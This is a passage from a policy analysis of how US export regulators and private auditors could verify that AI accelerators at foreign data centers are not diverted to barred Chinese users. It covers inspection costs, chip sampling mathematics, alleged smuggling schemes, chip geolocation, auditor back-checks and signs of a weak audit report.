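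Bribery takes even less time. In 1999 prosecutors charged eight Agriculture Department inspectors at New York's main produce market with taking cash, often about $50 an inspection, to understate the quality of fruit and vegetables so that wholesalers could pay growers less. The operator of the example site earns $53 million a year from its hidden Chinese customer and could offer far more. Inspectors should work in pairs that change from visit to visit, so that the operator would have to bribe two people who may not know each other.

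Even honest inspectors find less when their visits are predictable. Many American air-quality monitors run only one day in six, on a schedule that the government publishes. Zou (2021), in *Unwatched Pollution*, used satellite data to show that the air near them was about 1.6% dirtier on days when they were off. Some BIS visits are predictable too. GAO reported that where no export control officer covers a country, BIS sends teams of agents for about two weeks at a time, generally between May and September, after Congress has approved the budget and money is left for travel. Advance notice to the host government removes whatever surprise remains.

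### A government that inspects what it promotes

Two federal agencies have struggled to promote an industry and police it at the same time. The Atomic Energy Commission did both for nuclear power until a 1974 law split it up and created the NRC. The Interior Department agency that ran those offshore inspections also sold drilling leases and collected billions of dollars in royalties. Interior broke it up after the Deepwater Horizon explosion in 2010.

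BIS is part of the Commerce Department, which also helps American companies sell abroad. Another Commerce agency, the International Trade Administration (ITA), finds foreign buyers for American exporters and sometimes does end-use checks when no BIS officer is available. Between fiscal years 2021 and 2023, ITA staff did 14 checks on firearms buyers. In 11 of them, the official was also responsible for recruiting buyers from that country to an American gun show, and twice the official registered the company being checked for the show while completing the check. GAO did not establish that any of these checks was wrong. Commerce accepted that the duties could conflict and agreed to write rules for them.

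For AI chips, the conflict is within national policy. The administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for both exporting the full American "AI technology stack" to willing allies and strengthening enforcement against diversion, according to Miller & Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid-Year Update* (2026). A BIS inspector who found a barred customer at the example site would be reporting a violation in a project that the President may have announced in person.

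The UAE shows how many interests can affect one decision. In the Federal Register, BIS justified the July 2026 rule by describing the UAE as a regional leader in controlling sensitive trade, a major defense partner that had helped the United States against Iran, and a source of more than $1 trillion in American investment. BIS also said it works closely with Emirati authorities to monitor sensitive trade. The security argument is reasonable, because an ally that can't buy American chips may build on Chinese ones, and American officials would then see nothing.

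Just Security replied that the UAE appeared to have made no new security commitments in return. It reported that Commerce had approved the earlier shipments only after pressing the UAE on its investment pledges, and that G42's chairman had bought a half-billion-dollar stake in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his envoy Steve Witkoff. It said only that such ties "may also have helped", but they create the appearance of a conflict, and outsiders can't tell from the published reasons how much weight each interest carried.

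The same government has punished export violations heavily. BIS counted about $324 million in penalties in 2025, up from $16 million in 2024, and its investigators helped bring charges in March 2026 over $2.5 billion of servers that allegedly went to China through companies in Southeast Asia. It has also blacklisted Megaspeed. These actions are good evidence that officials will act against a private company, but weaker evidence that they would act against a project backed by a friendly government. BaFin's treatment of Wirecard shows that a regulator can side with a national favorite without being paid.

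Congress could reduce the conflict by moving the inspectors out of Commerce, but a drafter can help without a new law by having the inspectors' report on the example site go to the Defense, Energy and State departments on the day it goes to BIS. Those departments already help to judge licence applications, and an official could then suppress the report only if all three also kept quiet about it. Congress also gets a yearly account of end-use checks under a 2025 law, according to Akin's *Department of Commerce Required to Annually Report Export Licensing Information to Congress* (2025). Congress could ask for that account to list data centers separately.

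### Inspector-days for one site and for 50

The table gives estimates for a full yearly audit of the example site by government staff. The times are assumptions, and a working day is 7.5 hours.

| Task | Assumption | Inspector-days |
|---|---|---|
| Count the chips | Two people, 15 minutes for each of 300 serial numbers | 20 |
| Check chips recorded as off site | Two people, two days | 4 |
| Test physical and network security | Three specialists, four days | 12 |
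| Check staff vetting | 60 names, one hour each | 8 |
| Trace who owns the customers | 40 customers, one day each | 40 |
| Analyse usage logs | Two analysts, five days | 10 |
| Plan, travel and write the report | | 26 |
| Total | | 120 |

Tracing customers takes a third of the time, though this is the least certain estimate. A site with five large tenants would need much less time, and one that rents to thousands of small companies could need several times as much.

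Resident staff cost more. Two residents working 200 days each, with 60 days of help from visiting specialists, come to 460 inspector-days a year. Scaling up from this assumes that a visiting inspector can spend 150 days a year on audits after leave, training and other duties. Each inspector is estimated to cost about $650,000, based on the 2025 budget request, which included $19.5 million for overseas enforcement and planned for 30 officers. That amount may cover other expenses, so the true cost per person could be lower.

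| | Yearly visit | Resident staff |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector-days, example site | 120 | 460 |
| Inspector-days, 50 such sites | 6,000 | 23,000 |
| Inspectors needed for 50 sites | 40 | 120 |
| Yearly cost, 50 sites | $26 million | $78 million |
| Yearly cost per site | $520,000 | $1.56 million |

At the NRC's hourly rate, the resident option would cost about $1.1 million per site, so the estimate is probably the right order of magnitude. Even $1.56 million is 0.25% of what the example site could earn in a year, and a fee could cover it.

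Finding enough inspectors would be harder than finding the money. Yearly visits to 50 sites would use up all 40 of the extra overseas officials BIS has requested, leaving none of them for its ordinary work on machine tools, sensors and firearms. Resident inspectors at 50 sites would take nearly twice the 65 officials BIS hopes to have in total. Host governments might also accept a week's visit but refuse to give two American officials a permanent office inside a national project.

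### Work to give the public inspectors

BIS would get more from a small staff by having it check the auditors. Suppose its inspectors made one unannounced visit a year to each site and spent 30 inspector-days on each visit, with 5 spent counting 75 serial numbers, 15 tracing 15 customers, and 10 on travel and writing. Fifty sites would need ten inspectors and about $6.5 million, or $130,000 per site.

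If the private auditor had signed a clean report while 350 accelerators were missing, the BIS visit would have a 53% chance of exposing the false report. A penalty of $2.8 million would then be enough to deter an auditor protecting $1.5 million in future profit, compared with $30 million if the chance of exposure were 5%. If BIS visited one site in five, the chance would drop to about 11% and the penalty would have to be about $14 million.

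Random sampling works for chips, but customers are better chosen mainly by size. The hidden Chinese customer in the earlier example rents 3,000 of the site's 35,000 accelerators. At most 11 customers can each rent that many, so inspectors who examined the 11 largest and four others at random would be sure to include it. BIS staff are also better placed than a private auditor to recognise it, because they can compare customer names with intelligence reports, licence applications and the watch list. If customer data may not leave the host country, they could bring a list of suspect names and search for matches on site.

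Inspectors should also do a complete 120-day audit of a few sites, to keep the skills that the FAA allowed to decline. Auditing five sites a year, chosen at random, would take another four people. BIS should also make some of its visits before most of the chips arrive. Only about 3% of its checks now happen that early. If BIS licensed the example site's chips in two stages, a team visiting between them could still make the operator fix a customer register or a badge system.

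## Judging whether an audit report can be relied on

Even if BIS visited the example site every year, its inspectors would be there for only a few days, and a bank or chip supplier might never go. Otherwise, they all depend on the auditor's report. A clean report is evidence of compliance only if a violator would have had trouble getting one, so a reader can judge each claim by how easily a dishonest operator could have obtained the same wording.

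### The contract behind the report

The reader should ask for the engagement letter, the contract between the auditor and its client, along with the report. The letter should show who hired the auditor, who can dismiss it, and who controls the findings.

Tom's Hardware's *Malaysia and Singapore step up Nvidia AI chip probes* reports that Megaspeed, a Singapore company that Commerce has since blacklisted, announced on 12 November 2026 that it had hired a US law firm to count its accelerators and independently assess its compliance. Malaysia's prime minister said there was no evidence that the company's hardware had left his country. But Megaspeed did not disclose how many accelerators it owned, what BIS had examined on its own visits, or whether BIS had found violations. Outsiders can't tell whether a count is complete without knowing how many accelerators the company owns. A law firm also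 owes its client loyalty, and legal privilege may let the client decide who sees the findings. Such a report deserves more weight if the firm sends it to BIS and the client on the same day.

Next, the reader should compare the auditor's tests with the licence conditions, line by line, and check the wording of the conclusion. "In our opinion the site complied" is the strongest form. "Nothing came to our attention" usually means the auditor did less work. A report on "agreed-upon procedures" gives the results of tests the client accepted in advance, with no conclusion about compliance.

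The report should also state which dates and buildings it covers. According to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026), BIS counts linked sites together, which can include sites that balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. An auditor who visited one address should explain how they established that the operator's other sites were separate.

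### How many chips to sample

If 2% of the 35,000 accelerators are missing, 700 are gone. A serial number drawn at random from the exporter's list then has a 98% chance of belonging to a chip that is present. The chance that all n chips in a sample are present is 0.98ⁿ, and the auditor wants it to be no more than 5%:

0.98ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.98 = 148.3

A sample of about 150 chips is enough. If only 0.2% are missing, the auditor needs about 1,500 (ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.998 = 1,496.4). The table again assumes that two people spend 15 minutes on each chip.

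| Share missing | Chips missing | Sample for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Inspector-days | Chance that a sample of 150 finds a gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 700 | 149 | 10 | 95% |
| 1% | 350 | 299 | 20 | 78% |
| 0.2% | 70 | 1,497 | 100 | 26% |

A reader can also work backwards from the sample size to estimate how many chips could be missing. If the sample had no gaps, dividing three by the sample size gives roughly the largest share that could plausibly be missing. For a sample of 150 chips that share is 2%, so nearly 700 chips could be missing even if the auditor found all 150. If the auditor found one unexplained gap in 150, the best estimate is about 230 missing chips, which justifies a full count.

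The auditor has to draw the sample from the whole site. If the operator has sold ten complete racks and left convincing shells in their place, an auditor who saves time by checking about 150 chips in three racks has only a 6% chance of opening one of the shells.

### When the operator controls what the auditor sees

These percentages all fall to zero if the operator picks the sample, even if half the chips are missing. They also fall to zero if the operator closes one hall for supposed maintenance on the day of the visit and the missing chips are all from that hall.

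Someone could also fake the chips. In the $2.5 billion server case, federal prosecutors allege that the defendants shipped the real servers to China, then placed thousands of non-working replicas in warehouses in Southeast Asia, where they were present for an August 2025 audit by the server's manufacturer. According to the Justice Department's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence*, a defendant and a broker then prepared some of the replicas for a Commerce Department inspection, using a hair dryer to remove and reattach serial-number stickers.

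The manufacturer, Supermicro, says the people involved deceived it too. Its compliance staff had put shipments on hold and started audits. Nonpro Archive's *How prosecutors allege Supermicro-linked employees and associates diverted AI servers to China* (2026) reports that prosecutors allege one defendant managed the auditors' access, arranged for a "friendly" auditor and helped produce false leases for data-center space. The Next Web's *The dummy server and the chip war* also reports an allegation that one company auditor was away from the site, enjoying himself at the front company's expense. A broker has since pleaded guilty, according to The Vanguard USA's *Exposed GPU monitors reveal Nvidia B300s on China IPs* (2026), but that does not prove the allegations against anyone else.

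The operator of the example site could also borrow real chips from a sister site. If the auditor only counts accelerators, ten borrowed racks would hide 700 missing ones. Matching serial numbers would reveal this, unless the operator moves the stickers or the licence lets chips move freely between the two sites. The auditor should read each number from the chip itself, have the chip sign a random challenge with its built-in key, and send teams to both sites on the same day.

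### Evidence that the operator doesn't control

An unannounced visit leaves the operator no time to move racks before the auditor arrives. A GB300 rack weighs about 3,300 pounds, so moving ten of them takes lorries, lifting gear and probably several days. A report should state how much notice the operator had and whether anyone delayed the auditor at the gate.

In *Export Auditors as Market-Powered Export Enforcement*, Grunewald proposed that BIS accredit private auditors to make random visits. Grunewald estimated that about 70 inspections a month for every million chips would give a 95% chance of detecting a diverted chip within six months, at a cost of $2.5 million a year. That is about $3,000 an inspection, enough to count servers and open a few but not to trace customers. The importer would hire the auditor, so BIS would still need to guard against lenient audits.

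Seals can shorten repeat visits. After a full count, the auditor can put a numbered, tamper-evident seal on each of the roughly 490 racks and record the numbers. On the next visit, two people could check every seal in a day and open only the racks whose seals had been broken or replaced. Repairs also break seals, so the operator has to log each repair. Someone could remove a whole rack without breaking its seal, so the auditor still has to count the racks.

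The chip maker's and server maker's records can expose chips that have already left. Engadget's *Restricted NVIDIA chips were installed at a Chinese data center* reports that Bloomberg found a GB300 rack a Shanghai company had pledged as loan security, and traced its serial number through a public warranty database to the Taiwanese server maker Gigabyte. *Tchajwanci vystopovali čipy od Nvidie v datovém centru v Šanghaji*, a report in the Czech newspaper Hospodářské noviny citing Reuters, says Gigabyte then traced the serial numbers of servers found in the Shanghai data center to shipments it had made to a customer in Malaysia in late 2025, but said it did not know how they had reached China.

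The example site's auditor should ask Nvidia and the server maker whether any of the site's serial numbers have appeared in a repair request or warranty claim from another country. A match would be strong evidence of smuggling, but finding none would be only weak evidence against it, since smugglers have good reason not to make warranty claims.

### Chips that report their location

A trusted server can also use the signed challenge to locate a chip by timing the reply. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets a signed reply within two milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away. If the chip were in Shanghai, roughly 3,800 kilometres away, the round trip would take at least 38 milliseconds. Because an operator can only delay a reply, a distant chip can't appear to be nearby as long as the key stays inside the chip.

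This would turn the chip count from a sample into a nearly complete census. If 70 accelerators were missing, they would fail to answer or answer too slowly, and the auditor could go straight to those. *Should We Track AI Chips?* (Tavenner, 2026), from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, compares such checks with physical, mail-in and video inspections, inventory software and other tracking methods. Only physical inspections and timed replies met its standards for security and accuracy. In more than 10 million simulated scenarios, physical inspections never detected more diverted chips per dollar than timed replies.

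But Avellar (2026) pointed out in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* that the method provides little information while chips are in transit or in a warehouse. An operator could therefore claim that silent chips are spares or under repair, and the auditor would have to find them in person. Avellar also warned that operators could stage video inspections or fake them with AI, so video is a poor substitute for visiting the site.

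As of late 2026, no BIS rule requires chips to report their location. In 2025, Nvidia privately demonstrated location software that customers could choose to install, according to TRT World's *Nvidia developing chip location tech to curb AI processor smuggling*. An auditor using such a tool should get the results from Nvidia, because a printout from the operator is no stronger evidence than the operator's own claim.

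The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee passed in March 2026 would require exported chips to have a security mechanism, chosen by the Commerce Department, within a year of enactment. Rehman (2026) noted in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that one option is "periodic" on-site audits, which need not be random or unannounced. Another is a company attestation, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). That could amount to a self-declaration. The Semiconductor Industry Association called the tracking requirements "potentially infeasible", but Representative Bill Foster, a co-sponsor, says Nvidia told him privately that it could meet them. In November, senators were considering adding the bill to the annual defense bill.

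### Reading the section on remote access

A perfect chip count and 35,000 prompt replies from Malaysia would not show who is using the chips. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* estimates that rented capacity abroad supplies two-fifths of China's AI computing power, so a reader should give the report's coverage of who uses the chips at least as much attention as the count.

The records from the ownership checks that BIS requires are mostly customers' own statements, and evaders "will not admit as much", as NYU's *Trust, But Verify…Therein Lies the Rub* (2024) put it. The audit report should therefore state where the auditor obtained ownership records for each sampled customer and name the last company or person the auditor traced ownership to.

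How the auditor chose which customers to check affects what it could find. A check of the largest accounts would include a barred company that rents 3,000 accelerators through one account, but might miss one that splits them among 30 shell companies with 100 each. A random sample of 40 out of 400 accounts would include at least one of those shells about 96% of the time. The auditor needs both methods, and even then it may review a well-disguised shell's file without recognising it as a shell.

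Usage logs provide evidence that ownership records can't. The site's accelerators have about 307 million hours available in a year, and customer use, the operator's own use and idle time should add up to that figure. An operator who removed the 3,000-accelerator customer from its records would have to record 26 million busy hours as idle. If a busy accelerator draws about 2 kilowatts before cooling and an idle one a third of that, the electricity meter would show about 4 megawatts more than the records could explain. The auditor should get the meter readings from the utility. Malaysia's trade minister has said that data centers there will have to disclose their chip imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA, which could give auditors another figure to compare.

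Auditors can also use logs to identify customers that no longer qualify for an exemption. The exception for recommender systems doesn't cover systems that include generative models, according to Legal 500's *Why BIS's New Remote-access Rule Turns Cloud Architecture Into An Export-control Issue* (2026), so even one language-model training job on a cluster using that exception would be a serious finding. At small sites, the auditor also needs to calculate each customer's share of the site's computing power. According to Holland & Knight, BIS interprets an older rule as covering chips for a data center where a restricted company uses more than half the computing power, even if the site's total is below the newer 12,000,000 TPP limit.

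### What the auditor found and what the operator fixed

A site with 35,000 accelerators and a large staff will have some faults. The factory auditors described earlier reported about six violations per visit, so a report that lists no faults suggests that the auditor either didn't look hard or left out the small ones.

The reader should look closely at problems that disappeared before the final report. Comparing the draft with the final report is the easiest way to see which findings the auditor softened. If 40 chips were missing on Monday and present on Thursday, the operator may have found them in a storeroom or brought them back from somewhere they shouldn't have been. The auditor should record where they were in between, with evidence from outside the operator. Similarly, closing a barred customer's account doesn't undo the training the customer has already done, so BIS still needs the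 customer's name and past usage.

### Testing the auditors with back-checks

A reader with one report can judge only that report, but BIS, with reports from many sites, can test the auditors who wrote them by rechecking a random sample of their work. In Gujarat, engineers repeated a random 20% of auditors' readings. BIS can calculate its own recheck rate from how likely it wants it to be that a bad audit is caught.

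Let q be the chance that a false report comes to light without a back-check, r the share of reports BIS back-checks at random, and d the chance that a back-check exposes a false one. If these chances are independent, the total chance of exposure is

p = 1 − (1 − q)(1 − r × d)

Raising p from 5% to 30% requires an r × d of about 26% (1 − 0.70 ÷ 0.95). The penalty needed to deter the example site's auditor would then fall from $30 million to $5 million.

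| Chance that a back-check exposes a false report | Share of reports to back-check |
|---|---|
| 100% | 26% |
| 80% | 33% |
| 53% (350 missing chips, 75 serial numbers checked) | 50% |
| 20% (a well-hidden customer) | Checking every report gives only 24% exposure |

If the back-checks are good, back-checking one report in three is enough. To detect hidden customers, BIS would do better to improve the back-checks than to make more of them, for instance by giving the inspectors intelligence that the auditor lacked. The back-check should also come soon after the audit, because after six months an auditor could plausibly claim that the chips had disappeared since its visit.

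### Comparing auditors' results

BIS can also compare how often each firm reports violations, but serious ones are so rare that the comparison would take many audits. Suppose one site in ten has a serious violation and a good auditor catches eight in ten of them. That auditor would report a serious violation at 8% of its sites, so it would have a 43% chance of finding none in ten audits. The chance of finding none drops below 5% only after 36 audits.

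BIS can detect a lenient auditor sooner by counting minor faults. If other firms report an average of six per audit and one firm reports only 30 in ten audits, a count that low would occur by chance less than once in 10,000 times, provided that faults occur independently and the sites are similar. BIS can be more confident that the sites are similar if it assigned the auditors at random. Otherwise, it can compare reports on the same site before and after the operator changed firms. But if every firm is lenient, none will stand out, so BIS needs its own staff to do some audits as a benchmark.

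Results bunched just inside a limit are another warning sign, as the invented pollution readings in Gujarat were. Suppose licences let operators keep up to 1% of their chips off site for repair, and 15 of the 16 reports very close to that limit are just below it. If reports were equally likely to fall on either side, 15 or more would be below the limit about one time in 4,000.

But operators can control some of these numbers honestly. A careful operator might cap its restricted customers at 195 accelerators because the limit is about 200. Bunching just below a limit is therefore a reason to back-check those sites' reported figures against the raw logs, not proof that the auditors cheated.

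### Letting insiders report

Some violations are easier to learn about from employees than to find in an audit. Selling 700 accelerators would involve the people who pack them, transport them and update the inventory. If ten employees know and each has a 1% chance of reporting it in a given year, BIS has about a 10% chance of hearing. Tripling each person's chance to 3% raises the total to 26%, roughly what back-checking a third of the reports would add. Only three people might know about a hidden customer, which gives BIS a 9% chance even if each has a 3% chance of reporting it.

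The licence could require the operator to post BIS's contact details at the site in the languages its staff speak, and forbid it to retaliate against staff who use them. The auditor's junior staff need the same protection, because they know which tests were skipped. BIS should find out whether the host country punishes employees for passing company records to a foreign government, and warn staff if it does. Paying whistleblowers might also help. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, a 2025 Senate bill, would have BIS give them a share of the resulting fines. Rewards and grudges can both produce false tips, so BIS should treat a tip as grounds for an unannounced visit, not as proof of a violation.

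### Signs of a weak report

Any one of these signs may have an innocent explanation, but a reader who sees several should ask for a second audit before relying on the report.

- The operator can dismiss the auditor, or won't show the engagement letter.
- The auditor tested fewer conditions, buildings or dates than the licence covers.
- The conclusion rests on what "management represented", or the auditor was "unable to verify" something important.
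- The report gives no sample size, or one too small for the loss it claims to rule out.
- The operator chose the racks, logs or customers, or closed an area during the visit.
- The operator had more than a day or two of notice.
- The serial numbers came from stickers or the operator's spreadsheet.
- Many chips are off site, and the only proof is a letter, like the trustee's letters that EY accepted at Wirecard.
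- The customer checks stop at sign-up documents, or the usage hours don't add up to the site's capacity.
- There are no minor findings, or the operator fixed every problem before the final report.
- The auditor billed too few hours for the tests it describes.
- Whole passages or photographs match the same firm's report on another site.
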